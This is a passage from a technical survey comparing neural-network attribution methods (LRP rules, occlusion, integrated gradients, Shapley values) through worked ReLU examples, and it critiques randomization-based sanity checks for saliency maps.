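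We can check this on the two-layer network from the earlier sections, f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(2·x₁ − 0.5·x₂), at (1, 2). The derivatives are 1 − 2 = −1 for x₁ and 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 for x₂. Multiplying them by the inputs 1 and 2 gives −1 and 3, the same scores that LRP-0 gave through message passing.

Sarpong and Commey limit this result to networks without biases. The proof by Ancona and colleagues also covers networks with biases, provided that zⱼ includes the bias and the bias keeps its share of the relevance. If a program leaves the bias out of the denominator, the equality fails.

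It also fails for other nonlinear functions. The function tanh, which levels off at 1, has a slope of about 0.07 at an input of 2, but the ratio of output to input there is 0.48, the average slope between 0 and 2. A sigmoid outputs ½ when its input is 0, so the ratio becomes very large for inputs near 0. At an input of 0.01 it is about 50, while the slope is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP-ε gave meaningless maps for sigmoid networks, with the scores concentrated on a few features, and they suspect these large ratios are the cause.

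Zero-fill occlusion uses an average slope for any network. Setting feature i to zero changes the output by the distance the feature moves times the average slope along the way:

f(x) − f(x with xᵢ = 0) = xᵢ · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x with αxᵢ in place of xᵢ) dα

The other features keep their values throughout. (Integrated gradients also averages a slope, but along a path on which all the features change together.)

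In the two-layer network, let x₁ rise from 0 to 1 while x₂ stays at 2. The second neuron computes ReLU(2·x₁ − 1), so it outputs 0 until x₁ passes ½. The output's slope is 1 over the first half of the path and −1 over the second. The average slope is therefore 0, which makes the occlusion score 0. LRP-0 uses only the slope at the end of the path and gives x₁ a score of −1.

The gap between the two scores depends on where the slope changes. If it changes by sₖ as the feature passes the value tₖ, then

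LRP-0 score − occlusion score = Σₖ tₖ · sₖ

In the example, the slope drops by 2 at ½, which gives ½ · (−2) = −1. For a smooth function, the sum becomes an integral of the second derivative times the feature's value, so the gap measures the model's curvature along that feature. A bend affects the gap little near zero and most near the feature's actual value. LRP-0 gives a positive feature a lower score than occlusion does when the feature's effect diminishes as it grows, and a higher score when the effect increases.

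The two methods must therefore agree if the output changes at a constant rate as the feature goes from zero to its value. A linear model always meets this condition, so both methods give each feature a score equal to its weight times its value. Ancona and colleagues prove that integrated gradients also gives these scores for linear models. A deep network can meet the condition for one pixel in one image without being linear overall. For a square of pixels, the occlusion score should be compared with the sum of the LRP-0 scores inside the square. Fading out more pixels at once can switch more neurons on or off, so agreement becomes less likely as the square grows.

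If relevance propagation and occlusion give a pixel different scores, the network's response to that pixel must be nonlinear somewhere between zero and the pixel's actual value. The methods' different choices explain why they can disagree, but an actual disagreement also reflects the model. Sarpong and Commey argue that when two methods differ in their baselines or other choices, their disagreement reflects those choices and not the model, which is too strong for this pair.

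### Four small functions

The table compares the methods on four functions, including the two-layer network. Occlusion uses zero fill, and the Shapley values use a zero baseline. Biases receive their share of relevance under LRP-0 but none under the z⁺-rule. Each pair of numbers gives the scores of x₁ and x₂.

| Function and input | Output | Occlusion | LRP-0 | z⁺-rule | Shapley value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
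| (a) ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (1, 1) | 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |
| (b) ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |
| (c) ReLU(x₁ − x₂) at (2, 1) | 1 | (1, −1) | (2, −1) | (1, 0) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| (d) ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(2·x₁ − 0.5·x₂) at (1, 2) | 2 | (0, 3) | (−1, 3) | (2/3, 4/3) | (−0.5, 2.5) |

In (a), the output rises with x₁ + x₂ until the sum reaches 1 and then stays at 1, so either feature alone is enough. Removing one leaves the output unchanged because the other is still there, so occlusion gives both features zero. LRP-0 also gives both zero, because the function is flat at (1, 1). It assigns the output's relevance to the bias of the second neuron. That neuron has a relevance of −1 and a total input of 1, to which the bias contributed −1, so the bias receives the full +1. The two methods agree, but neither credits the features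 that produced the output, so agreement between two maps is weak evidence that either is informative.

Ancona and colleagues describe what may be the same effect in a sigmoid network that recognised a handwritten zero. Integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle of the digit, but occlusion of single pixels didn't. When they removed pixels in the order each map ranked them, the occlusion ranking had the larger effect at first, but after about 20 pixels the integrated gradients ranking did. They suggest that no single pixel in the middle mattered much because the others could stand in for it, while removing several together lowered the network's score.

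The output of function (b) stays at zero until x₁ + x₂ passes 1, so removing either feature takes away the whole output, and occlusion gives each a score of 1. The occlusion scores therefore distinguish (a) from (b), but the z⁺-rule scores don't, because the rule gives each feature one half in both cases. The rule leaves out the neuron that caps the output in (a) and the negative bias that sets the threshold in (b).

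Shapley values have the same limitation. In (a), adding x₁ raises the output by 1 if x₂ is absent and by 0 if x₂ is present. In (b), these changes are 0 and 1, so the Shapley value of x₁ is ½ in both cases. Sarpong and Commey point out that occlusion measures only one of the changes that Shapley values average, the one when all other inputs are present.

Every method that divides the whole output among the features and treats interchangeable features alike must give each feature one half in both functions. Occlusion distinguishes (a) from (b) because its scores don't have to add up to the output of 1; they add up to 0 in (a) and 2 in (b). LRP-0 distinguishes them only because the bias absorbs the difference. Without the bias in the denominator, it would also give each feature one half in both cases.

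Ancona and colleagues generalise this conflict with a property they call Sensitivity-n. A method satisfies it for a given n if, for every group of n features, the scores add up to the change in output from removing the whole group. Occlusion of single features satisfies it for n = 1 by definition. A complete method with a zero baseline satisfies it when n is the total number of features. They prove that none of the methods they analyse, including LRP-ε and occlusion, can satisfy it for every n unless the model is linear. In function (a), for example, removing either feature alone has no effect, so both scores would have to be 0. But removing both lowers the output by 1, so the scores would also have to add up to 1.

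### When one feature suppresses another

In (c), x₂ lowers the output from 2 to 1, and every method in the table except the z⁺-rule gives it a negative score. LRP-0 gives x₁ a score of 2, its contribution before x₂ is subtracted. Occlusion gives x₁ a score of 1, because x₂ already cancels 1 of that 2, so removing x₁ only lowers the output from 1 to 0.

LRP-0 becomes unstable when the two features nearly cancel. With x₁ at 2 and x₂ at 1.9, the output is 0.1 and the LRP-0 scores are 2 and −1.9. If x₂ rises to 2.1, the neuron switches off, the output falls to 0, and both scores become 0. The occlusion scores barely change, from (0.1, −1.9) to (0, −2). Another propagation rule can't help when the output is zero, because there is no relevance to propagate.

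*Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (Dejl, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this problem with a neuron that estimates heart attack risk as ReLU(0.9·x₁ − x₂). x₁ is chest pain, and x₂ is pain that gets worse with breathing, which makes a heart attack less likely. For a patient with both symptoms, the output is 0, and gradient-based methods, which the paper takes to include LRP, give both symptoms a score of zero. Without the second symptom, the output would have been 0.9.

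Occlusion detects only one side of this conflict. It gives x₂ a score of −0.9 but x₁ a score of 0, because removing the chest pain can't lower an output that is already zero. The Shapley values, 0.45 for x₁ and −0.45 for x₂, show both sides. Dejl and colleagues propose a method that keeps positive and negative influences separate. They report that, on average, 49% of the neurons in fully connected networks take part in conflicts that gradient-based methods neglect. Such conflicts are therefore common, but the percentage doesn't measure how much they change the scores of the input features.

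In (d), x₁ gets a score of 0 from occlusion, −1 from LRP-0 and 2/3 from the z⁺-rule. LRP-0 is closer to occlusion than to the z⁺-rule, as it is for the other three functions. Anyone who compares "LRP" with occlusion therefore needs to name the rule. Using LRP-0 compares two kinds of slope, and using the z⁺-rule also tests the effect of discarding negative contributions.

### The dark pixel

A pixel can matter because it is dark. Take a detector with a single pixel x between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and the output

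f = 1 − x

Consider a linear model with a single input pixel, where a black pixel, with value zero, gives the highest possible output, 1. LRP-0 multiplies the weight by the pixel value, so the pixel gets zero relevance and the bias gets all of it. Zero-fill occlusion replaces the pixel with the same value, so the output doesn't change and the pixel again scores zero. The two methods must agree here because the function is linear, even though the score they agree on doesn't reflect that the black pixel gives the highest output.

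Filling the pixel with mid-grey (0.5) lowers the output from 1 to 0.5, so occlusion gives the pixel a score of 0.5. The zᴮ-rule instead compares the pixel with its maximum possible value, 1. Its numerator is the size of the weight times the pixel's distance below that maximum, 1 · (1 − 0) = 1, so the pixel receives the whole output as relevance.

Ancona and colleagues point out that a network needs some value for every pixel, so the value that stands for "missing", called the baseline, is also a value that a real pixel can have. They add that gradient × input and LRP can also be interpreted as using a baseline of zero, even though the user never chooses one.

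The brightness that zero represents depends on how a program encodes the image. If black is −1 and white is 1, the same detector computes f = 0.5 − 0.5u, where u is the new pixel value. LRP-0 now gives the black pixel a score of (−0.5) · (−1) = 0.5. Zero-fill occlusion also gives 0.5, because it now replaces black with mid-grey. The picture and the detector's output are unchanged, but both scores have risen from zero to half the output. Blank pixels could receive relevance in the handwritten-digit experiment by Bach and colleagues for the same reason.

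Sarpong and Commey list an attribution axiom called missingness, under which a feature equal to its baseline value must get a score of zero. With a black baseline, a method that gave a black pixel any credit would break this axiom. A zero score makes sense if black means there is nothing to see, but not if the model detects dark things. In that case, the user has to pick a different baseline.

### Two networks, one function

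Occlusion depends only on a network's outputs, so two networks that compute the same function always get the same occlusion map, as long as the squares and the fill are the same. LRP doesn't have this property, implementation invariance, in general. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate the failure with two small networks:

f = ReLU( ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂) )

g = ReLU( ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂) )

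Network f subtracts 1 after applying the inner ReLU to x₁, while network g subtracts it before. The inner results differ only when x₁ is below 1, and both networks then output zero, so f and g compute the same function. At the input (3, 1), both output 1, but Sundararajan and colleagues report that LRP gives them different relevance maps.

Whether it does depends on how LRP-0 treats the biases. If LRP-0 leaves them out of the denominator, the contributions to the output neuron of f are 3 and −1, which add up to 2, so its relevance of 1 is split into 1.5 and −0.5. In g, the contributions are 2 and −1, which add up to 1, so the relevances are 2 and −1. The bias inside the first hidden neuron receives no relevance, so x₁ receives the full 2.

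| Method | f at (3, 1) | g at (3, 1) |
|---|---:|---:|
| LRP-0, bias left out | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| LRP-0, bias keeps its share | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| Zero-fill occlusion | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |

The second row must be the same for both networks because it is gradient × input, and the gradient depends only on the function. But its scores add up to 2 rather than to the output, 1. The scores in the first row do add up to the output, but they change with the implementation. With biases in the network, LRP-0 can't both conserve the output and give the same scores for both implementations in this example, although integrated gradients does.

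Sundararajan and colleagues trace the failure to the chain rule, which doesn't hold in general for the finite steps that LRP uses in place of derivatives. It holds for a chain of functions with one input each, because the ratios cancel, but it can fail when a neuron has several inputs, or a bias that acts like one.

The z⁺-rule is not implementation-invariant, even without biases. The earlier example with a dummy input, ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(x₁), equals ReLU(x₂), but at (1, 1) the rule assigns the inputs relevances of (½, ½) when the network computes the long expression and (0, 1) when it computes the short one. Sarpong and Commey list LRP as implementation-invariant for its standard rules. That is correct for LRP-0 in a ReLU network if the biases keep their shares of the relevance, but not for the z⁺-rule, which is surely a standard rule by now.

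The argument for requiring implementation invariance is that chance, such as the random starting weights, can determine which version of a function training produces, and an explanation of what the function does with the pixels shouldn't depend on chance. Someone who wants to know how one particular network computes its answer might want the scores to differ. But a heatmap shows only the pixels' scores, so a reader who sees x₂'s score go from −0.5 to −1 can't tell that the position of a bias caused the change.

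### An impossibility theorem

Integrated gradients and Shapley values avoid this problem, and both are complete and linear. Linearity means that the scores for a weighted sum of two functions are the same weighted sum of each function's scores. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for moderately rich model classes, using the scores from any complete and linear method to infer how a model behaves can do no better than random guessing. Neural networks easily meet this richness condition.

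Two functions of a single feature illustrate the difficulty:

p(x) = x

q(x) = 2·x − 4·ReLU(x − 0.75)

The functions p and q are both 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, but q rises to 1.5 at x = 0.75 and then falls. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, completeness requires the only feature to receive the whole output difference of 1 for either function. Yet a small increase in x from 1 raises p and lowers q. A user therefore cannot tell from the score of 1 whether making the pixel slightly brighter would raise or lower the output.

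Linearity extends the problem to many features. If a model is a sum of functions that each take one feature, a linear method can score each feature from its own function alone. The other features then don't help determine whether a particular feature behaves like p or like q.

The theorem is a worst-case result. It doesn't establish how often trained image networks contain such pairs, and a complete and linear map may still reflect the model's behaviour. It shows that completeness and linearity don't guarantee that the scores answer a user's question. Sarpong and Commey incorrectly summarize it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but integrated gradients satisfies both of the theorem's premises.

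Neither LRP nor occlusion fits the theorem neatly:

| Method | Complete? | Linear? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-fill occlusion | no | yes |
| LRP-0, bias keeps its share | only without biases | yes |
| z⁺-rule, bias gets nothing | yes, if the baseline output is zero | no |
| Integrated gradients, Shapley values | yes | yes |

Occlusion is linear because it subtracts one output from another, but it isn't complete, since its scores didn't add up to the output in functions (a) to (c). LRP-0 is linear for ReLU networks because the gradient is. The z⁺-rule isn't linear. At (1, 1), it gives scores of (1, 1) for ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) and (1, 0) for ReLU(x₁). Linearity would require scores of (0, 1) for their difference, but the rule gives (½, ½). Composite LRP isn't linear either if it uses the z⁺-rule in some layers. LRP-ε with a fixed ε is neither complete nor linear, because the fraction of relevance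 it loses depends on the size of each neuron's total input.

A method that the theorem doesn't cover can still have the problem it describes. Occlusion gives the feature a score of 1 for both p and q, since setting the feature to zero lowers both outputs by 1. The z⁺-rule also gives 1 for both. Occlusion is complete for any model that adds up separate functions of single features, so for those models it has the same weakness as integrated gradients.

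LRP-0 gives 1 for p and −2 for q, and the negative score correctly reflects that q is falling at x = 1. This is possible because the bias in q absorbs the remaining 3 units of relevance. A network with one input and no biases couldn't compute q, since its output is a straight line on either side of zero. But the score of −2 is misleading for someone who wants to know the effect of removing the feature, because it implies that the output would rise, when it would fall from 1 to 0.

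## Randomization tests: does the map depend on the trained model?

For a function with two inputs, we can work out by hand what each input does and compare that with its score. Nobody can do this for a network with millions of weights. Adebayo and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker test, which doesn't need a true map to compare with. They destroy what the network has learned and check whether the map changes. Their argument goes like this:

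1. An attribution map is supposed to explain what a particular trained network does with an image.
2. Whatever the network learned in training is stored in its weights.
3. Replacing the weights with random numbers destroys this, so the network now does something else with the image.
4. If the map stays the same anyway, it can't be explaining what the trained network learned.

The gradient of a linear model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the map. A map that ignored the weights would be useless for finding a fault in the network, because it would look the same with or without the fault. But a map that changes with the weights can still be wrong.

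Most of the later objections concern step 3, or how to decide that a map has "stayed the same" in step 4.

### Destroying the weights

In the cascading version of the test, Adebayo and colleagues start with the top layer, which produces the logits. They replace its weights with random numbers, compute a new map and compare it with the original. Then they randomize the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights are left. In the single-layer version, they randomize one layer and keep the others as trained, which shows how much the map depends on that layer.

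For photographs, they used Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and randomized it in 17 steps. They also used small networks that classify handwritten digits (MNIST) or pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). They compared the maps by rank correlation, with and without absolute values. For the ImageNet photographs, they also used SSIM and the correlation of edge directions.

Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights did, so both methods passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed even when the whole network was random. For another network, trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays, guided backpropagation gave virtually the same map as for a network with random weights.

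Sixt's earlier paper on the z⁺-rule also reported a bug in these guided-backpropagation maps, so the finding that they don't change at all may be exaggerated. In later experiments, guided-backpropagation maps still changed less than those from gradient methods.

Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on the similarity measure. For Inception v3, Grad-CAM's SSIM scores were about as high as those of guided backpropagation, which failed the test.

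Gradient × input and integrated gradients gave a mixed result. In their maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. The rank correlation with the trained model's maps also stayed high for absolute values, but with the signs kept, it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The maps still showed a bird, but which parts counted for or against the class had become arbitrary.

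### Why the bird stays visible

Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the image, so the image can be visible in the map whatever the gradient is. For example, if half the pixels have the value 0 and the other half the value 1, the first half score 0 and the second half score their gradient. If we draw two gradients at random, with positive and negative values equally likely, the rank correlation between their maps is 0 when we keep the signs but about 0.86 when we take absolute values first.

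With absolute values, all the zero pixels rank below all the others in both maps, which alone produces the high correlation. With signs, the zero pixels are in the middle of the ranking, and a pixel that ranks above them in one map is equally likely to rank above or below them in the other. In a similar experiment, Adebayo and colleagues multiplied a fixed image by random vectors and found that the structure of the image dominated the product. The effect was strongest for images with many zero pixels, such as handwritten digits on a black background.

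This matters for LRP because LRP-0 is the same as gradient × input in a ReLU network. Adebayo and colleagues left LRP out of their main comparison, although they mention the equivalence and ran the cascading test for LRP-ε on handwritten digits in an appendix. Their results for gradient × input apply to LRP-0, but we can infer little from them about composite LRP or the z⁺-rule. The z⁺-rule also has a separate problem with the upper layers.

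They didn't test a sliding square either. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) tested two related methods, which learn what part of an image to mask. Their maps became less similar to the originals as more of the model's layers were randomized, so both methods passed.

### Training on the wrong labels

The second test randomizes the training data instead of the weights. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label "7", and trained a new network until it got more than 95% of these labels right. The network could only do this by memorizing the labels, and on new images it did no better than guessing. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels, using the same test images for both.

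If a method gives the same map for both networks, the map can't explain how an image's content relates to its label. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. A map that looked the same after this reassignment would not explain how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis.

They ran this test only on the digits and the clothing. The results resembled those of the first test. Gradient maps changed substantially, as did maps from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of the image. Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation changed visibly this time, but it still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so a person could easily have mistaken the map for a sensible explanation. Gradient × input and integrated gradients again kept the shape of the digit, but many of the signs changed.

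### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector is a simple image-processing program that marks sharp changes in brightness, without a network or training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with several attribution maps of the same photographs and found a striking resemblance, especially to guided backpropagation. The outline of a dog in a map for the class "dog" therefore does not by itself show that the network recognised the dog, since the edge detector draws the same outline.

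They explain part of the resemblance with a network that has only one convolutional layer and adds up all of its outputs. A row of six pixels is enough to show how this works. Let the pixels have brightness 1, 1, 1, 4, 4 and 4, and for each pair of neighbours a and b, let a neuron compute

ReLU(2a − b)

The weights 2 and −1 are arbitrary. The five neurons output 1, 1, 0, 4 and 4. In a uniform area, both neurons that use a pixel are active, so the pixel's gradient is 2 − 1 = 1. The third neuron, which covers the jump from 1 to 4, is inactive, so the pixel just before the jump has a gradient of −1 and the pixel just after it has a gradient of 2. These two pixels stand out from their neighbours even though the network is untrained.

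So even the plain gradient, which passed both tests, can highlight edges in the image when the convolutional network is untrained. Sharp outlines are therefore poor evidence that a map reflects training. They aren't evidence against the map either, because a trained network may well rely on edges.

For guided backpropagation there is also a theoretical explanation. Adebayo and colleagues cite work by Nie and colleagues (2018), who showed that under certain conditions guided backpropagation and an older method, deconvolution, partly reconstruct the input image even when the weights are random. (Sarpong and Commey credit Adebayo and colleagues with showing that deconvolution fails the weight test, but they didn't test it.)

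### The sign and the task

In a 2018 note, Sundararajan and Taly objected that integrated gradients fails the cascading test only if the signs are ignored. According to *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, by Binder, Weber and colleagues, the method passes once the signs are kept. The note's title suggests that it responded to an earlier, shorter paper by Adebayo's group. The group's full paper reports results with and without the signs, and the two sides hardly disagree about the numbers.

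Whether to compare signed or absolute values depends on how people will use the map. If they will read red as evidence for a class and blue as evidence against it, scrambling the signs changes the map completely. If they will see only a heatmap of absolute values, the maps from the trained and random networks may look alike to them, and the warning by Adebayo and colleagues applies.

The images and the task also affect the result. A map can stay the same because the method does not depend on the weights, or because the trained and randomized networks respond to the same pixels. Many ImageNet photographs show one object against a plain background, and even a random network may respond mostly to that object. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, call this a form of confounding.

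To separate the two explanations, they built images containing two objects, such as a geometric shape and a digit. They trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit, and left a third with random weights. A good map should highlight different objects for different networks. Maps from both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation did this, and they also differed from the random network's maps. On these tasks, the test gave no reason to prefer the gradient to guided backpropagation.

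This is strong evidence that guided backpropagation isn't just an edge detector, which would have outlined both objects every time. The original result still stands, though, because guided backpropagation can reflect which parts of an image matter to the network and still be a poor guide to what the network uses within a single object.

Binder, Weber and colleagues cite a similar finding by Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2021), who found that the same methods performed very differently depending on the model and the task. In weather forecasting, for example, *GNN-VIEW* (2026) tested a network that represents the atmosphere as a graph, randomizing its weights with five different seeds. Integrated gradients and gradient × input both did well, for a forecast of Hurricane Laura and for 100 other forecasts, half chosen at random and half for their large errors.

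### What survives when the upper layers are random

Cascading randomization starts at the top, so for most of the test the lower layers still have their trained weights. Binder, Weber and colleagues argue that a faithful map should then keep some of its structure. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, it can't affect the output, whatever the upper layers do, so its score should be zero before and after randomization.

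They tested this on VGG-16 by keeping the network up to layer 12, randomizing everything above it five times and computing composite LRP maps for three photographs. Both before and after randomization, scores were strong on the outline of a fish, a man's face and hat, and a golf ball, and weak on the surface of a lake and the grass. They also used LRP to explain the summed activations of layer 12, without any class. The lake and the grass were already faint in that explanation, so the lower layers were responsible for their weak scores.

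Pixels that the lower layers do respond to could still gain or lose importance when the upper weights change. But a theorem in the same paper shows that strong activations tend to keep their influence. Take two groups of neurons in one layer, where every activation in the first group is at least K times as large as any in the second. The next neuron multiplies them by random weights, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero, and adds them up. If the total from the large activations is positive, the probability that the total from the small ones exceeds it is at most

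½ − (1/π) · arctan(K/γ), where γ = √(number of small activations / number of large ones)

For K = 10 and groups of equal size, this is about 3%. It rises to 25% if there are a hundred times as many small activations as large ones, so the effect is weaker when weak neurons greatly outnumber strong ones.

But the random weights can be positive or negative, so a strong activation will probably still matter but may now count against the class. This fits what Adebayo and colleagues found for gradient × input, where randomization preserved the magnitude of the scores but not their signs. It is another reason to keep the signs when comparing maps.

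Networks with skip connections change even less. A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, bypassing the layer's weights. Suppose a neuron receives 5 through the skip connection and 1 through the trained weights, for a total of 6. If random weights turn the 1 into −1, the total is still 4. Binder, Weber and colleagues randomized single layers of ResNet-34, which has many skip connections. For the three photographs they tested, the network's 1,000 logits before and after randomization were clearly correlated.

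When they randomized a layer near the top, the LRP map also barely changed. They split this map into the relevance that had passed through the skip connection, which was practically unchanged, and the weaker relevance that had passed through the weights, which changed a lot. Step 3 of the original argument fails here because random weights in one layer didn't make the network do something very different, so a map that changed completely would have misrepresented the network.

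The skip-connection result is weaker evidence about complete randomization, because all the other layers of ResNet-34 were still trained. In general, similarity between the maps before and after randomization is weak evidence against a method when only a few upper layers are randomized, and much stronger evidence when all layers are.

*FedXCrop* (2026), a paper on recognising crop diseases, shows how easily the two can be confused. It reports the rank correlation between the original map and the new one, averaged over 40 images of apple plants:

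| Random layers | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---:|---:|
| Classifier only | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Classifier and last block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Four more blocks | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

The paper concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails and that low-level image structure determines much of its map, regardless of what the classifier learned. But if image structure alone determined the map, the correlation would have stayed high throughout the randomization. It dropped sharply when the middle layers were randomized, which suggests that the map depended on what those layers had learned.

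### Why noise gets the best score

Low similarity after randomization counts as a good result, which Binder, Weber and colleagues show is a problem for SSIM. SSIM is the product of two terms, one of which depends on the covariance of the maps and is close to zero when the maps are unrelated. The researchers also prove that, among maps whose covariance isn't negative, the expected SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero. A program that ignored both the image and the network and output new random numbers each time would therefore get a nearly perfect result.

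The calibration by Adebayo and colleagues already hinted at this. They compared random noise with the gradient maps of 50 photographs, and all four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero. This confirmed that a high value means real similarity, but it also means that a value near zero can come from noise.

Gradient maps score well on these tests partly because gradients in deep ReLU networks vary so erratically that they statistically resemble noise. The maps do depend on the weights, so they legitimately pass, but this doesn't mean that a gradient map is better than a smoother map that changed less. Binder, Weber and colleagues prove similar results for rank correlation and for the average squared difference between maps.

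Some later papers follow only part of this advice. *Playing the network backward* (2026) omits SSIM because of the criticism. It randomizes the network step by step, but its results table gives the similarity after every layer has been randomized, which avoids the problem of trained lower layers. However, one of its two remaining measures is the rank correlation of absolute values, which noise also minimizes.

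Other measures can fail in the opposite direction, making maps look similar even when their highest-scoring patches differ. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps are proportional. For the explanations that its own model produces, the cosine was still 0.963 after all the weights were randomized, but only 10.9% of the patches in the original top tenth remained in the top tenth, compared with 10% expected by chance. The random-mask method RISE also had a cosine close to 1.

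A constant background alone can produce such values. In the earlier RISE example, the relevant patch scored 0.9 and irrelevant ones 0.5. If two maps of ten patches each have one 0.9, in different places, and 0.5 everywhere else, they mark different patches as relevant, but their cosine similarity is still 0.95.

### When two kinds of test disagree

Binder, Weber and colleagues also compared the randomization test with a test of faithfulness. They used ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, and the first 1,000 validation images of ImageNet. For the faithfulness test, a form of pixel flipping, they blurred the 30 regions with the highest average scores in each image, one after another, and recorded how fast the probability of the class fell.

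The methods ranked in almost opposite order on the two tests. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse on the randomization test, because their maps changed less than those of the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients. But they were much better at finding regions whose removal lowered the probability. This suggests that the randomization test doesn't measure the quality of a map.

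The result is a good reason not to rank methods by how much their maps change, but it is weaker as a defence of guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation highlights edges, and blurring a region mainly removes its edges and fine texture. An edge detector might also do well on this test, but the comparison didn't include one. Several of the researchers, including Binder, Montavon and Samek, had helped develop LRP. This doesn't weaken their proofs, but it makes an independent comparison that tries other replacements for the covered regions more desirable.

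They acknowledge that neither test is perfect, because the randomization test uses an implausible network and the faithfulness test uses implausible images. They prefer the faithfulness test because it at least examines the trained network people intend to use. They advise using randomization as a yes-or-no test of whether the weights affect the map at all.

### Attempts to repair the test

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) proposed two new versions of the test, meant to fix its known faults. The first deals with noise by averaging the maps from 50 copies of the image, each with small random changes, before comparing them. They also randomized the layers from the bottom up, so that trained lower layers couldn't preserve the old pattern.

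As expected, averaging made the gradient methods look worse, while the z⁺-rule and guided backpropagation hardly changed. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise that averaging removes explains a small part of the differences between methods.

The second version doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores of each map into bins and computes the entropy

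ξ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the fraction of scores in bin i. Entropy is low when most scores fall in a few bins and high when they are evenly spread. The result of the test is the relative increase in entropy when the whole network becomes random. With two bins, for example, a map with 90% of its scores in one bin has an entropy of 0.33, and a map with half in each has 0.69, so the entropy has risen by 113%.

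The reasoning is that a random network contains no useful information, so its map should be less orderly. The test takes little computation because it needs only two maps, and it avoids the measures that reward unrelated noise. But a histogram doesn't record where the scores are, so the test would find no change if randomization moved every high score to a different part of the image without altering the set of values.

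Hedström and colleagues applied this version to ten attribution methods and, as a control, to random scores. The rankings differed greatly from those of the original test, and guided backpropagation now ranked above the gradient. The random scores ranked lower than in the original test, as they should, but LRP-ε, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad sometimes ranked below them by small margins. No method was best on all the networks and datasets.

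A reliable test should give consistent results under small disturbances and react strongly to large ones. Both properties were measured and combined into a score from 0 to 1. Each repaired version of the test beat the original in 12 of 16 comparisons, but many of the differences were small, and all the scores lay between 0.52 and 0.74. The repaired tests are better on average, but not reliable enough to decide between two methods with similar results.

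All ten methods changed to some degree when the weights did. By the yes-or-no standard, then, they all pass, including guided backpropagation.

### What a pass and a fail justify

Passing a randomization test shows that the weights affect the map, but not that the scores are on the right pixels or have the right signs. Suppose a program computes a gradient map and then flips it from left to right. It also flips the random network's map, so the rank correlation and SSIM between the two maps stay the same. The flipped method therefore passes whenever the original does, although it puts every score on the wrong side of the image. Reversing all the signs would also leave the results unchanged.

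A method can even pass the test by reacting too strongly. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies gradient × input so that the map of a bird goes almost blank when only the top layer of VGG-19 is randomized. But the lower layers still respond to the bird and the network still computes a logit for every class, so a blank map doesn't obviously describe this network better than a map that still shows the bird.

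Failing a randomization test can be more informative than passing one, under the right conditions. If every weight is random and the logits have changed, but the signed map is still the same, the method can't show what this network learned, because it would produce the same map for a broken network. Under weaker conditions, maps can stay similar for reasons that don't count against the method, such as trained lower layers, skip connections, black pixels or an image with only one object in it. Sarpong and Commey call the tests necessary but not sufficient for an explanation. Passing is necessary only if randomization has changed how the network responds to the image.

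Occlusion has an advantage here because its scores are differences between the network's outputs. If an occlusion map stays the same after the weights are randomized, the network's responses to the covered squares have also stayed the same, at least relative to the original score. The map still describes the network's function correctly, even if that function has little to do with training. LRP does not guarantee this, because a propagation rule can discard the effect of the upper weights as it passes relevance down through the layers. An unchanged LRP map may therefore be due to the rule rather than the network.

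## Why some relevance rules give almost the same map for every class

A photograph of a zebra next to an elephant should have one map for "zebra" and a different one for "African elephant". Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, computed both maps for VGG-16 using LRP with the zᴮ-rule in the first layer and the z⁺-rule everywhere else, and each map showed both animals. For other photographs, the maps for the three most probable classes were almost identical on VGG-16, AlexNet and GoogLeNet, and so was a map for ten classes drawn at random from the top hundred.

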